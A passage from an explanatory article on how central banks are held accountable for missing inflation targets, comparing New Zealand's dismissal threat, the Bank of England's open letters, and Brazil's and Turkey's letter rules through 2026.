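Brash gave three reasons why he had not been dismissed. He had run a visibly tight policy since 1994, and he said he had consistently been more pessimistic about inflation than most other forecasters. The second claim is doubtful for the first breach, since private forecasters were predicting it while the bank still expected inflation to peak at 1.8%. His third reason was that the agreement required him to run policy "with the intention" of staying in the range, so a figure outside the range was not automatic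 grounds for dismissal. But the directors and Birch both said publicly that their verdicts depended on inflation returning to the range within a reasonably short time.

A penalty based on conduct, unlike one tied only to the inflation figure, protects a careful governor from bad luck. But it also brings back the problem of private information, because the governor knows more about his reasons than the people judging them do.

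### Whether the band was too narrow

Inflation had stayed in the top half of the 0 to 2% range since 1991, and the public had come to treat the 2% ceiling as the target. So a small surprise was enough to cause a breach. Brash said in October 1995 that he would rather aim for the middle, because inflation of 1.8 or 1.9% left no room for error.

Holding inflation inside such a range on a one-year horizon can require wide swings in interest rates and the exchange rate, a problem economists call instrument instability. After the 90-day rate doubled in 1994, it stayed between 8.2 and 10.3% until at least August 1996. The New Zealand dollar rose by 15% against the currencies of the country's trading partners between January 1994 and August 1996. But much of the inflation came from a building boom, especially in Auckland, where construction costs rose by 11.8% in the year to March 1995. A stronger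 currency makes imports cheaper but does little to the price of building a house, so much of the burden of controlling inflation fell on exporters, even though that inflation had started elsewhere. The bank also acted abruptly to keep inflation above the floor of the range. In September 1991 it eased policy sharply, and by October the currency was at its lowest level in five years.

Brash replied that the strict range had built credibility. He warned in 1996 that a wider one might raise expected inflation and make the bank slower to react. Although unemployment had fallen from 11% to 6% in under four years, he expected underlying inflation to peak at no more than 2.6%, which was remarkably low by the country's past standards. None of the main political parties was campaigning for a return to high inflation.

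The evidence better supports Brash's argument about keeping inflation low through a boom than his argument about bringing it down. Underlying inflation had already fallen from almost 17% at the beginning of 1985 to about 5% when he signed the first agreement. He acknowledged that other countries had reached low inflation without such dramatic institutional changes, and that the public's expectations had not yet fallen fully into the 0 to 2% range.

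Razzak (2026), in *What The RBNZ Monetary Policy Statements Tell Us About Inflation Targeting*, credits institutional credibility with keeping inflation between 1 and 3% on average over 35 years. He found that some measures of expected inflation explain about 40% of actual inflation, while interest rates show no correlation with it. This is evidence that expectations matter, but it cannot separate the effect of a strict band or the threat to dismiss the governor from the effect of having a public target.

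A target band of one percentage point either side of the midpoint fits Mishkin and Westelius's general advice, but it may have been too narrow for a small economy that depends on trade and farm exports. Occasional misses are normal in their model, but in New Zealand each one raised the question of whether the governor should be dismissed.

Politicians settled the matter after the election of October 1996, when the National Party needed the support of New Zealand First, a populist party, to form a government. Their coalition's first substantive announcement was a wider range of 0 to 3%, and Birch and Brash signed the new agreement on 10 December. The bank accepted the change but had not sought it, according to Croaking Cassandra's *Raising the inflation target….in 2002* (2016). Inflation, at 2.3%, was now back inside the range without having fallen. The new agreement (New Zealand Gazette,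 1997) still made the bank "fully accountable" for movements outside the band, even when a shock had caused them. Brash called the change modest, and a month later he acknowledged that a slightly wider range might have some advantage, because a narrow one could make the bank too active.

### From a single governor to a committee

The main dates come from the Reserve Bank of New Zealand's *History of the Remit and policy targets agreement* and from the agreements themselves.

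| Date | Inflation target | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| March 1990 | 0 to 2% by December 1992 | Governor alone decides policy |
| December 1990 | 0 to 2% by December 1993 | |
| December 1996 | 0 to 3% | |
| December 1999 | 0 to 3% | Bank must seek to avoid unnecessary instability |
| September 2002 | 1 to 3% over the medium term | |
| September 2012 | 1 to 3%, with a focus on 2% | |
| March 2018 | Same | Employment objective added |
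| April 2019 | Same | Committee replaces the governor as decision-maker |
| Early 2021 | Same | Committee must assess its effect on house prices |
| June 2023 | Same | House prices move from the remit's objectives to the committee's charter |
| December 2023 | Same | Employment objective removed |

The bank describes the 2002 change as a narrowing of the target range, but it also raised the midpoint from 1.5 to 2%. The words "over the medium term" mattered more because they let inflation leave the range for short periods, and the bank no longer had to fight every temporary rise. The focus on the 2% midpoint took effect when a new governor, Graeme Wheeler, started in September 2012. The bank reasoned that without a stated midpoint, people's expectations could drift to either end of the range.

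Until 2019 the governor alone made monetary policy decisions. Howard, in *NZ Reserve Bank may be less of a 'fiefdom'*, reported that economists generally welcomed the plan for a committee. The reform that created the committee also replaced the Policy Targets Agreement with a remit issued by the minister. Brash had pointed out in 1996 that a minister had to find somebody willing to accept the target before appointing a governor, and the remit removed that check on politicians.

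The employment objective, which required the bank to support the highest sustainable level of employment, lasted less than six years before a centre-right government removed it. The current remit still requires the committee to avoid unnecessary volatility in employment. In May 2026 the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, advised New Zealand to leave the remit alone for its full five-year cycle. It argued that frequent changes make policy less predictable and mistakes more likely (quoted in *RBNZ’s frequent remit adjustments risk policy error, OECD warns*, The Business Times, 2026).

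The advice may not last. In July 2026 the leader of New Zealand First, which had wanted employment and growth goals in 1996, favored restoring the employment objective, and in August the Labour Party promised to do so. The election that followed left no bloc with a majority, and coalition talks were beginning in late November, according to Qazinform's *New Zealand faces uncertain political future as coalition talks begin* (2026).

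The committee's current remit, which the Reserve Bank of New Zealand (2026) restated in June, is to keep "future annual inflation" between 1 and 3% over the medium term, with a focus on 2%. Because the goal refers to future inflation, a high figure today does not by itself breach it. Inflation was 3.1% in February, and the bank provisionally forecast 4.2% for the second quarter as war raised fuel prices. Governor Anna Breman attributed above-target inflation mainly to geopolitical tensions and fuel costs, and repeated that the aim was to return to 2% (Xinhua, *New Zealand central bank outlines inflation outlook amid uneven recovery*, November 2026). Under the 1990 agreement, she would probably have had to seek a new target or face a review.

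### A penalty that nobody wanted to use

Economists have often compared New Zealand's system to Walsh's contract. Unlike the penalty in that contract, dismissal cannot be scaled to the size of the miss, and it was out of proportion to a miss of a few tenths of a point. The *New Zealand* study reports that nobody thought policy was too loose when the question of dismissal came up in 1996. Sacking Brash would have removed an official who was keeping interest rates high to fight inflation, and investors might have concluded that the government cared less about inflation. In effect, the penalty for a small miss was a formal inquiry and a public explanation.

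Brash said that this was uncomfortable enough to matter, and that the public limit had made the bank make hard decisions earlier. But he was defending a system that had just cleared him, and publicity alone might have had the same effect. Although nobody carried out the threat, it also had a drawback. Having to justify the governor's position whenever inflation left the range put pressure on the bank to adjust policy more actively than the designers had intended.

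A milder sanction than dismissal is not to reappoint an official whose term has ended. Croaking Cassandra's *Thinking about the MPC* calls this the most plausible point at which someone who sets monetary policy badly might face consequences. It avoids a public sacking, but a minister who wants lower interest rates could also use it against an official who has done the job well. The 1989 Act offered some protection, because the minister could appoint only a governor whom the board had recommended. When a committee sets policy, outsiders also need to know who supported which decision to hold members accountable. The Reserve Bank of New Zealand's *Enhanced Monetary Policy Committee transparency changes announced* (2026) describes a new charter that attaches members' names to their votes.

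## The United Kingdom: a public letter when inflation misses the target

In Britain, the Governor of the Bank of England must send a public letter to the Chancellor of the Exchequer, the country's finance minister, explaining why inflation is off target whenever it misses by more than one percentage point. The Governor does not risk dismissal for the miss. In New Zealand, a miss of 0.2 points was enough for the central bank's directors to review Don Brash's performance. British inflation was 8.1 points above target in July 2022, and this led to an exchange of letters, as a miss of 1.1 points had in 2007.

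### From Parliament to the committee

For most of its history the Bank of England had no written goal. It began in 1694 as a private bank that raised money for a war with France, and Parliament nationalized it in 1946 without defining its purpose. Salib and Ghazaleh (2025), in *The Bank of England's statutory monetary policy objectives*, explain that this suited both the Bank's officials, who feared that a written mandate would restrict them, and politicians, who did not want to give up control of interest rates. Margaret Thatcher repeatedly rejected her Chancellors' proposals for an independent central bank.

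The government adopted an inflation target in October 1992 but kept setting interest rates itself. On 6 May 1997, a few days after Labour won a general election, the new Chancellor, Gordon Brown, announced that the Bank of England would set them instead. Parliament passed the Bank of England Act the following year.

Under the Act, the Bank must maintain price stability and, subject to that, support the government's economic policy, including its objectives for growth and employment. The Act requires the Treasury to define price stability at least once a year in a letter known as the remit. Since 2004 the definition has been a yearly rise of 2% in the consumer price index (CPI). Before that, the target was a yearly rise of 2.5% in an index that left out mortgage interest.

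A nine-member Monetary Policy Committee decides how to meet the target but does not set it, so it has instrument independence without goal independence. Its main tool is Bank Rate, the interest rate the Bank pays on money that commercial banks leave with it overnight. Members decide by majority vote, and the Bank publishes the votes.

The Treasury also has a reserve power to direct monetary policy in "extreme economic circumstances". No government has ever used it, and doing so would suspend the Bank's monetary policy objectives. New Zealand's override did not require an emergency.

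A yearly remit is unusual. The Bank told Parliament in December 2026 that other countries review theirs perhaps every five years, according to ABC Money's *Bank of England tells MPs independence should stay but machinery can improve*. A government could use the yearly letter to loosen the target before an election, but Chancellors have kept it at 2% since 2004. They have changed the rest of the remit more freely. The government's economic policy, which the Bank must support as its secondary objective, now includes energy security and cutting greenhouse gas emissions to net zero. In 2023 a House of Lords committee counted 31 matters that the Bank as a whole had to consider and asked the Treasury to shorten the list, as City A.M.'s *Bank of England needs 'pruning' to deliver* reported.

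### What the Governor must explain

The Chancellor expects a letter if CPI inflation goes above 3% or below 1%. Exactly 3% is not enough. Inflation of 3.0% in February 2026 required no letter, while 3.3% in March did. According to HM Treasury's *HMT open letters between the Governor of the Bank of England*, the Governor must cover five things:

- the outlook for inflation, and why it has moved away from the target
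- what the committee is doing about it
- how long the committee thinks inflation should take to return to the target
- the trade-off the committee has made between inflation and swings in output
- how all this meets the government's objectives for monetary policy

The Bank publishes the letter with the minutes of the committee's next meeting. This gives the committee time to agree on a strategy, but the letter can appear some time after the inflation figure. The letter about July 2022, when inflation was 10.1%, is dated 22 September. The Governor must write again after three months if inflation is still more than a percentage point from the target. The Chancellor replies in public, and copies go to the Treasury Committee, whose members of Parliament scrutinize the Treasury and the Bank.

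The same procedure applies when inflation is too low, which avoids one of the objections to Walsh's contract. The British target is always 2%. Unlike New Zealand's target range, the one-point margin only determines when the Governor has to explain a miss.

All five points concern the causes of the miss and the plan for ending it. The Governor does not have to say whether the committee's earlier decisions were right, which was the main question Brash's directors asked.

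### How much freedom the remit leaves

The remit has long allowed inflation to move away from 2% temporarily after a shock, because forcing it back at once could cause unnecessary swings in output. In 2013 the Treasury reviewed the framework and extended this allowance to "exceptional circumstances", in which shocks are very large or last a long time. The committee may then face a harder choice between returning inflation to target quickly and protecting output, and it must explain that choice in the same terms as in an open letter. Under the 2013 remit, the committee might also let inflation deviate temporarily to avoid worsening a risk to the financial system, although another Bank committee is mainly responsible for those risks.

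The Treasury's 2013 review presented the revision as a continuation of the flexible inflation targeting that Britain had followed since 1992. The revision mainly gave the committee written permission to take longer to return inflation to target after a large shock, which became important after 2021.

Harrison and Waldron (2026), in *The MPC's remit and trade-off management*, explain what the remit leaves open. Both work at the Bank, and they treat the committee as if it were trying to minimize a loss. In each period the loss is

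(π − 2)² + λ(y − y*)²

where π is inflation, y is output, y* is the output the economy can sustain without pushing inflation up, and λ is the weight on output. The difference y − y* is called the output gap. The committee adds up these losses over all future periods, giving less weight to distant ones. Mark Carney, then Governor, suggested in 2017 that a λ of 0.25 was broadly consistent with the committee's past behavior. At that weight, output 2% below its sustainable level is as bad as inflation one point away from target.

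The government has never set a value for λ. Harrison and Waldron therefore call the remit an incomplete contract, in which the government fixes the main terms and the committee decides the rest. They say the committee has almost complete discretion when inflation is near 2% and shocks are small. After a larger shock, the letter and the Chancellor's reply can expose the committee's implied λ to public scrutiny.

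To see how much λ matters, suppose that a rise in import costs would add 3 percentage points to inflation if output stayed at its sustainable level, and that each 1% that output falls below that level lowers inflation by half a point. The figures below, computed for this reference from Harrison and Waldron's one-period model, give the best outcome for three values of λ.

| Weight on output (λ) | Inflation | Output gap |
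|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | −6.0% |
| 0.25 | 3.5% | −3.0% |
| 1 | 4.4% | −1.2% |

A λ of zero is hard to reconcile with the remit, which requires the committee to avoid unnecessary swings in output. The other two rows both seem compatible with the remit, although they differ by almost a point in inflation and by much more in lost output.

A Chancellor who reads that inflation is 4.4% cannot tell whether the committee put a high weight on output or faced a larger shock. In the example, a committee with a λ of 0.25 would also accept 4.4% if import costs added 4.8 points instead of 3. Output would be much weaker in that case, but the Chancellor cannot use this to distinguish the two explanations because nobody can observe the output gap. Harrison and Waldron point out that estimates of the gap are highly uncertain and that economists can revise them significantly for years afterwards. The committee's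 choice of λ is therefore hard to verify even with hindsight.

They also argue that the right λ depends on the kind of shock. When energy prices rise, petrol and heating bills go up almost immediately, but a rise in interest rates would take effect mostly after that increase had dropped out of the yearly inflation figure. They therefore suggest a high weight on output when responding to this direct effect. A moderate weight may be right as higher energy costs spread through supply chains to other goods. If workers start seeking higher wages and firms start raising prices to catch up, the committee should put less weight on output and respond more forcefully.

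This is sound economics, but it makes the remit less of a constraint. The Bank's own staff estimate how much inflation comes from each channel, so if the weight depends on their estimates, the committee can defend a wide range of inflation outcomes.

### Bean's estimate and the letters since 2007

In 1998 the economist Charles Bean estimated that inflation would be more than a point from target perhaps 40 to 60% of the time. At that rate the Governor would have been writing letters from the start, but the first came in 2007, ten years after independence. That decade was unusually calm, with few shocks that pushed inflation and output in opposite directions.

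The table groups the letters into episodes. The dates come mainly from the Bank of England's index of letters and, for recent years, from a trading calendar, Metals Mine's *UK BOE Inflation Letter*. The count for September 2021 to March 2024 is an estimate based on the remit's requirement of one letter every three months. The causes listed for 2025 and April 2026 are those the Governor gave, and those for earlier episodes are the main pressures on prices at the time.

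| Letters sent | Number | Inflation | Main causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2007 | 1 | Above 3% | Energy and food prices |
| June 2008 to March 2009 | 4 | Above 3% | Energy and food prices, then a weaker pound |
| February 2010 to February 2012 | 9 | Above 3% | Sales tax increases, a weaker pound, energy prices |
| February 2015 to December 2016 | 8 | Below 1% | Falling energy and food prices |
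| February 2018 | 1 | Above 3% | Fall in the pound after the Brexit vote |
| June 2020 to March 2021 | 4 | Below 1% | Covid pandemic, cheaper energy |
| September 2021 to March 2024 | 11 | Above 3% | Supply shortages, energy prices after Russia invaded Ukraine, wages |
| June to December 2025 | 3 | Above 3% | Food, regulated prices and taxes, labor costs |
| April and September 2026 | 2 | Above 3% | Energy prices during the war in the Middle East |

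That makes 43 letters in the 118 quarters from independence to September 2026, or a letter in 36% of quarters. For ten years Bean's estimate looked far too pessimistic, but it now seems only a little too high. Since the middle of 2021, a letter has gone out in 16 of 21 quarters.

The House of Lords committee gave a more favorable figure in 2023, finding that inflation had stayed within a point of target 87% of the time between 1997 and 2021. That is hard to reconcile with the letters. The episodes of 2010–12 and 2015–16 alone lasted about four of the 24 years, or about 17% of the period, but the committee's figure leaves only 13% for all misses.

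Britain's one-point margin is within the widths that Mishkin and Westelius recommend, but inflation has fallen outside it about twice as often as the maximum they would expect with a well-designed band. Either the shocks were larger than in their model or the penalty was too weak. The table mostly supports the first explanation, because energy prices, the exchange rate or a pandemic played a part in nearly every episode, and inflation missed in both directions. The table cannot show how much of the inflation after 2021 the committee could have prevented by raising interest rates sooner.

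### The letters of 2025 and 2026

On 18 September 2025 the Governor, Andrew Bailey, wrote to the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, about inflation of 3.8%. Bailey (2025) attributed about 0.4 points of the 1.8-point overshoot to food and about a point to services, where past wage growth had raised costs. He also blamed water bills, vehicle tax, and higher payroll taxes on employers. The government sets both taxes, so he was publicly telling the Chancellor that she was partly responsible for the miss. He wrote again on 18 December, when inflation was 3.2%. Bailey (2025) estimated that vehicle tax, water charges and similar prices accounted for about 0.4 points of the remaining 1.2-point overshoot.

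The explanations in Bailey's letters are specific, and his forecasts were reasonable. In September he expected inflation to peak at 4.0%, and it peaked at 3.8%. In December he expected it to be close to 2% from the following April. The outbreak of war in the Middle East then raised oil and gas prices.

The commitments are much vaguer. In both letters Bailey promised that monetary policy would return inflation to the target "sustainably in the medium term". He gave the same list of factors each time for how long this should take, such as how long a shock is likely to last and how fast interest rates affect the economy. His forecasts included rough dates, but he gave no deadline that the committee had set for itself.

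Bailey was vaguer still about the trade-off between inflation and output. The word "trade-off" does not appear in either letter, and he did not say how much output the committee was willing to lose. He came closest when he said that a weak labor market made it less likely that wages and prices would push each other up.

On the day of the December letter, the committee also cut Bank Rate from 4% to 3.75%. The cut was defensible because the committee forecast that inflation would fall quickly, and rate cuts take time to have an effect. It also shows that a letter does not commit the committee to tighter policy.

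The miss behind the April 2026 letter was much harder to explain. Bailey (2026) reported inflation of 3.3% in March, 0.3 points above the Bank's February forecast. Since the war began, average petrol prices had risen from 130 pence a litre to about 157, and diesel from 141 pence to 190. The Bank now expected inflation to be 3.3% in the third quarter and somewhat higher in the fourth. Its third-quarter forecast was 1.4 points higher than in February.

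Bailey repeated the promise about the medium term and the list of factors, and the committee held Bank Rate at 3.75%. This time he gave no approximate date for inflation to return to target, and referred instead to three scenarios in the Bank's latest report, which depended on energy prices and on how workers and firms responded to them. Uncertainty about the war is a good reason not to give a single date, but the scenarios included paths for inflation that Bailey could have summarized in the letter. *It's not the Bank of England's job to support the Chancellor* (Ormerod, 2026) reports that in the worst scenario inflation peaked at 6% and was still above 2% in 2028.

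Reeves replied the same day, acknowledging the forecast and saying that the government fully supported the committee's independence (HM Treasury, 2026). Most of the rest of her letter described the government's own measures, including frozen rail fares, £150 off energy bills, help for households that heat with oil, and a higher tax on electricity generators' excess revenues. She said the measures in her last Budget would take 0.4 points off inflation that year. She did not mention the estimate in Bailey's December letter that the Budget would add 0.1 to 0.2 points in 2027 and 2028.

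She did not object to anything in Bailey's letter or say whether the committee had struck the right balance between inflation and output, although Harrison and Waldron describe that as the purpose of the reply. Her earlier replies began in a similar tone. In September 2025 she noted the committee's forecast (HM Treasury, 2025), and in December she welcomed its assessment that inflation had passed its peak (HM Treasury, 2025).

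Same-day replies are normal. Chancellors also answered on the day of the letter in September 2022 (HM Treasury, 2022), September 2023 (HM Treasury, 2023) and June 2025 (HM Treasury, 2025). The Treasury must therefore see the Governor's explanation before the public does. A Chancellor who wanted to comment on the committee's judgement could not first hear what independent economists thought of it.

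### The position in late 2026

Inflation was 3.1% in August 2026, slightly lower than Bailey had predicted in April, but the outlook was getting worse. In September the committee voted six to three to keep Bank Rate at 3.75%, and the Bank said inflation would reach slightly over 4% in early 2027. The Standard's *BoE's Bailey says high energy prices make it harder to leave rates* reported that inflation had been above the target in all but three months of the past five years. Bailey described the evidence so far on how energy prices were affecting expectations as "quite subdued", but said the Bank could not wait for all the evidence because higher inflation might already have spread to wages by then.

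John Healey, who had replaced Reeves as Chancellor, issued a new remit on 28 October that kept the 2% target, described it as symmetric, and repeated that it applied at all times. ABC Money's *Healey keeps Bank of England's 2% inflation target and flags energy price* (2026) compared his letter with the previous year's. Reeves had emphasized how far inflation had fallen since its peak of 11.1% in October 2022, while Healey mentioned pressure from energy prices. Financial News' *Healey confirms 2% inflation target for MPC with CPI at 3.1%* (2026) noted that inflation was more than a percentage point above the target when he confirmed it. Healey let the committee decide how quickly to bring inflation back to target, though he could have given it more time or told it to hurry.

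On 5 November the committee voted eight to one to raise Bank Rate to 4%, the first increase since August 2023. According to UA.News' *Bank of England defends its independence ahead of parliamentary review*, the Bank's forecasts put average inflation above 2% in every year from 2021 to 2027.

The Treasury Committee had opened an inquiry on 24 September, ahead of the thirtieth anniversary of independence. In its announcement, *Is the framework for Bank of England independence still fit for purpose* (2026), the committee asked whether the remit still suited the economy, whether changes since 1997 had helped, and whether the right mechanisms existed both to protect the Bank's independence and to hold it accountable. It noted that inflation had averaged 2.5% since independence, against 7.3% between 1967 and 1997. That comparison overstates the benefit of independence, because the government had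 already adopted an inflation target in 1992, and inflation was low and stable for several years before the Bank began setting interest rates.

In its December evidence, the Bank defended the main principles of the system and opposed any change to the 2% target. It accepted that inflation had been well above target for much of the past five years. It told the committee that the open letter was relatively uncommon internationally, and that ministers had somewhat more discretion over appointments than in most major advanced economies. That discretion may matter more for accountability than the letter, because ministers can appoint people who share their views on interest rates without disagreeing with the Bank publicly.

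### Have the letters become routine?

Critics think the Bank has used its freedom to neglect inflation. Ormerod, writing in May 2026, pointed out that Bank Rate had only fallen since August 2023, even though inflation had almost always been above target, and he wanted an immediate rise to 5%. He also argued that eight years of high inflation could not reasonably count as the "medium term". Eight years is an exaggeration, since inflation was below 2% in April 2021 and September 2024, but the Bank's own forecast of seven years above target supports much of his argument. A promise to return to target in the medium term means little if the Bank can extend the deadline after each new shock.

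It is harder to judge whether the Bank should have acted faster. Higher interest rates could not have stopped the jumps in energy prices in 2022 and 2026, and they would have raised unemployment. But Castañeda and Romero, in *A plea to enhance the Bank of England's accountability*, point to mistakes that energy prices do not excuse. A year before inflation peaked at 11.1%, the Bank expected a peak of 4 to 5%, even though a broad measure of the money supply had been growing by more than 12% a year in the spring of 2020. They ask who is responsible for errors like this. The open letter does not show who is, because the Governor writes for the whole committee and does not have to review its past decisions.

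The three letters from September 2025 to April 2026 partly support the complaint that the procedure has become routine. Bailey used almost the same paragraphs on policy each time and said little or nothing specific about two of the five required points, the horizon and the trade-off. The formal consequence was also the same whether inflation was 3.3% or above 10%. Mishkin and Westelius's band has a similar weakness. Embarrassment could in principle grow with the size of the miss, but a Governor who has to write every three months probably feels less of it each time.

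The parts on causes are better. Bailey quantified the causes, compared inflation with earlier forecasts and identified the government's own contribution. Most of this is also in the Bank's regular reports, but the letter puts it in a short document that the Chancellor has to answer. The procedure makes the Bank explain a miss, but it has done very little to limit how long a miss lasts.

Harrison and Waldron's description of the remit as an incomplete contract fits this record well, though it is less accurate about who fills the gaps. In their account, the Chancellor can comment on the committee's judgement when replying to a letter, and the government can do so again in the yearly remit. But Reeves did not comment on it in April 2026, and Healey did not use his remit to set a horizon. The 2013 revision is the clearest case of a government addressing the trade-off directly, and it still did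 not choose a value for λ. Chancellors have good reasons to hold back. Pressing for lower inflation would make them partly responsible for higher interest rates, and asking for more patience could look like political interference.

City A.M.'s *It's time to revisit Bank of England independence*, a 2024 opinion article, suggested amending the 1998 Act to add explicit penalties for large or prolonged misses, possibly including removal of the Governor or other committee members. New Zealand's experience counts against this, because a Chancellor would probably be as reluctant to dismiss a Governor as Birch was, especially in the middle of an energy crisis with investors already nervous. It is also hardest to separate bad policy from bad luck when the miss is large.

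The House of Lords committee recommended in 2023 that Parliament review the Bank's remit and operations every five years. Such a review could cover what the letters leave out, including whether the Monetary Policy Committee's past decisions were sensible given what it knew at the time. It would also come late enough to examine the effects of those decisions.

The Bank also told the Treasury Committee that it was considering a monetary policy strategy statement, which would explain in advance how it responds to shocks and to misses of the target. If the statement covered how long the Monetary Policy Committee would normally tolerate different kinds of miss, the Chancellor and Parliament could compare each letter with it. At present they can compare a letter only with the previous one, which usually contains the same promise.

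## Brazil and Turkey: the same duty to explain, different protection from politics

Brazil and Turkey both have an inflation target with a tolerance band, and in both the central bank must explain a miss in a public letter, much as the Bank of England does. They differ in how easily a president can remove the governor who signs it. Since 2021 Brazilian law has given the governor a fixed term. In Turkey, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan removed three governors between July 2019 and March 2021, and inflation reached 85.5% in October 2022. Brazil's inflation had peaked at about 12% in April of that year.

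### What the two laws require

Brazil adopted inflation targeting in June 1999. Under *Decreto 3088* (Câmara dos Deputados, 1999), the central bank met its target if inflation from January to December fell within the tolerance interval. If the bank missed the target, its governor had to send an open letter to the finance minister explaining the causes, the measures that would bring inflation back within the interval, and how long they would take.

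Agência Brasil (2025), the state news agency, counts eight misses in the 26 years that this test applied. The worst was in 2002, when inflation was 12.53% against a ceiling of 5.5%. The only miss below the range was in 2017, when inflation was 2.95%, and even that miss of 0.05 percentage points below the 3% floor required a letter.

Turkey's rule is in its central bank law, which Parliament rewrote in 2001 after a banking crisis. The bank sets the inflation target together with the government. When it misses the target, or is likely to, Article 42 requires it to tell the government in writing, and the public, why this happened and what it will do. Unlike the Brazilian decree, the article doesn't require the bank to say how long the return to target will take. The law doesn't set a band either, and the bank itself adopted a margin of two percentage points around the target. The target has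 been 5% since 2012, and inflation has ended every year since 2013 above 7%, so the bank has been required to write a letter for each of those years.

### Brazil's move to a continuous test

In June 2023 Brazil's government decided to stop judging the bank by December's figure alone. The finance minister, Fernando Haddad, said that the change would make sharp rises in the Selic, Brazil's policy interest rate, unnecessary for controlling short-term price increases, as Brasil de Fato (2023) reported. He first described a system that would check compliance over 24 months. The version that President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva signed a year later, Presidency of the Republic's *Decree 12,079 of June 26, 2024* (2024), works differently:

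- From January 2025 the target applies every month to inflation over the previous twelve months.
- The bank breaches it when inflation is outside the tolerance interval for six consecutive months.
- After a breach, the bank must publish a letter and a note in its quarterly Monetary Policy Report, with the same three elements as before.
- It must write again if inflation is not back within the period that it gave, or if it wants to revise its measures or its timetable.
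- The government must give at least 36 months' notice before a new target or interval takes effect.

Brazil's inflation target is 3%, with a margin of 1.5 points on either side. The National Monetary Council sets it by majority vote. The government holds two of the council's three seats, and the central bank governor holds the third.

The table applies the new count to the official monthly figures. The figures for June 2025 to June 2026 appear in *IPCA e INPC* (2026), a release from IBGE, the national statistics institute. The August 2026 figure is an estimate worked back from September's.

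| Month | Inflation, 2025 | Months in a row above 4.5% | Inflation, 2026 | Months in a row above 4.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 4.56% | 1 | 4.44% | 0 |
| February | 5.06% | 2 | 3.81% | 0 |
| March | 5.48% | 3 | 4.14% | 0 |
| April | 5.53% | 4 | 4.39% | 0 |
| May | 5.32% | 5 | 4.72% | 1 |
| June | 5.35% | 6 (breach) | 4.64% | 2 |
| July | 5.23% | 7 | 4.44% | 0 |
| August | 5.13% | 8 | about 4.2% | 0 |
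| September | 5.17% | 9 | 4.58% | 1 |
| October | 4.68% | 10 | 4.63% | 2 |
| November | 4.46% | 0 | | |
| December | 4.26% | 0 | | |

The two tests give different results for both years. Under the old rule, the bank would have met its target in 2025 because inflation was 4.26% in December, although it had been above the ceiling for the first ten months. Under the new rule, the bank breached the target in June.

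For 2026, the old rule would probably have required a letter sooner than the new one can. For December's twelve-month figure to be at or below 4.5%, prices could rise by no more than 0.39% over November and December together, an IBGE official told Meia Hora's *Inflação perde força e fica em 0,14% em outubro* (2026). TNOnline's *Mediana de IPCA 2026 passa de 5,11% para 5,15%, aponta Focus* (2026) reports a median forecast of 5.15% for the year in the central bank's weekly survey, and the bank itself projected 5.6%. If either forecast is right, the old rule would have required a letter in January 2027. Under the new rule, the count that restarted in September cannot reach six before February, so the earliest possible letter is in March.

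Inflation had been above the limit since October 2024 (LatinNews, 2025), but the new count began only in January. By the time the bank wrote under the new rule, inflation had been above it for nine months.

### The letters of January and July 2025

Gabriel Galípolo became governor on 1 January 2025 and had to send his first letter nine days later. That letter, Banco Central do Brasil's *Carta Aberta explicando a inflação acima do limite superior* (2025), was written under the old rule and concerned inflation of 4.83% in 2024. His second, Banco Central do Brasil's *Carta Aberta sobre o descumprimento da meta de inflação* (2025), followed on 10 July, when twelve-month inflation was 5.35%. Both letters use one of the bank's economic models to estimate how much each cause contributed to the gap between inflation and the 3% target.

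| Cause (percentage points) | January letter | July letter |
|---|---|---|
| Import prices, including the exchange rate | 0.72 | 0.46 |
| Carry-over from past inflation | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| Output above its sustainable level | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Expectations above the target | 0.30 | 0.58 |
| Electricity surcharge | not listed | 0.27 |
| Other | −0.20 | −0.12 |
| Gap from the 3% target | 1.83 | 2.35 |

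This is more candid than most of the British letters. A central bank is supposed to prevent the economy from overheating and expectations from drifting from the target, and these two problems together accounted for 1.05 of the 2.35 points in July. Galípolo also reported that the bank had underestimated growth in 2024, which it first put at 1.7% and finally at 3.5%. He told the finance minister that investors' perception of the government's budget had helped push down the real, which lost 19.7% against the dollar between December 2023 and December 2024, more than the Turkish lira did. The split still depends on the bank's own model, and the bank warned in January that the estimates were approximate.

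The bank had already taken most of the measures Galípolo set out in July. It had raised the Selic rate by 4.5 percentage points since September 2024, to 15%, and expected to pause. Unlike Andrew Bailey in his letters, Galípolo gave a date, saying that inflation would be back inside the band from the end of the first quarter of 2026.

Inflation returned to the band in November 2025, about four months early. The bank had forecast 4.2% for March 2026, and the figure was 4.14%. But it had also expected inflation to stay inside the band from then on and to end 2026 at 3.6%. Inflation was above the ceiling again in May, and the bank's latest projection for the end of the year is two percentage points higher than the one in the letter. The bank has not had to write a new letter, because inflation returned within the stated period and has not since spent six months in a row outside the band.

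The date at which the bank aims to reach 3% has also moved. In July 2025 its policy horizon was the fourth quarter of 2026. By November 2026 it was the second quarter of 2028, with inflation projected at 3.5% even then. *A guinada do Banco Central* (Temóteo, 2026) reports that part of the market had already concluded from the June meeting's minutes that directors would accept inflation well above target to protect growth. In November Galípolo said that the pressure now came from a supply shock and no longer from an overheated economy, and that the bank was trying to combine its target with smoothing the business cycle (Jornal de Brasília, *Galípolo*, 2026). The Selic stood at 13.75%.

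### How the definition of a breach changes the incentive

Suppose inflation is steady at 3% and a tax increase then permanently raises the price level by 2%. Twelve-month inflation is 5% for the next twelve months, until the increase drops out of the comparison. That period always includes a December and lasts longer than six months, so inflation breaches the target under both of Brazil's tests, but the letters come at different times. After a February increase, the letter would come the following January under the old test and in August under the new one. After a November increase, it would come in January under the old test and in May under the new one.

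So the six-month rule excuses a price increase that reverses within a few months, such as one caused by a bad tomato harvest, but it does not excuse a lasting jump in prices, although people often describe it as a way of ignoring temporary shocks. The old test also excused increases that soon reversed, unless they coincided with December.

If a central bank wants to avoid writing a letter to explain a missed target, a December test makes that month's inflation matter far more than any other month's. Interest rates take longer than a few months to affect prices, so after a shock in September the bank can do little about that year's result. It might tighten too much to try to meet the target, or give up on meeting it that year. The continuous test removes the year-end deadline, which was the point of Haddad's argument.

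It creates some new temptations, though. A single month inside the band resets the count to zero, even if inflation is only just below 4.5%, as in July 2026, when it was 4.44%. Small changes in regulated prices can decide whether the count resets. Brazilian households received a one-off discount on their August electricity bills, and electricity prices rose by 7.98% in September when it ended. Electricity makes up about 4% of the index, so the discount could have taken as much as 0.3 points off August's inflation, roughly the gap between the estimate in the table and the ceiling.

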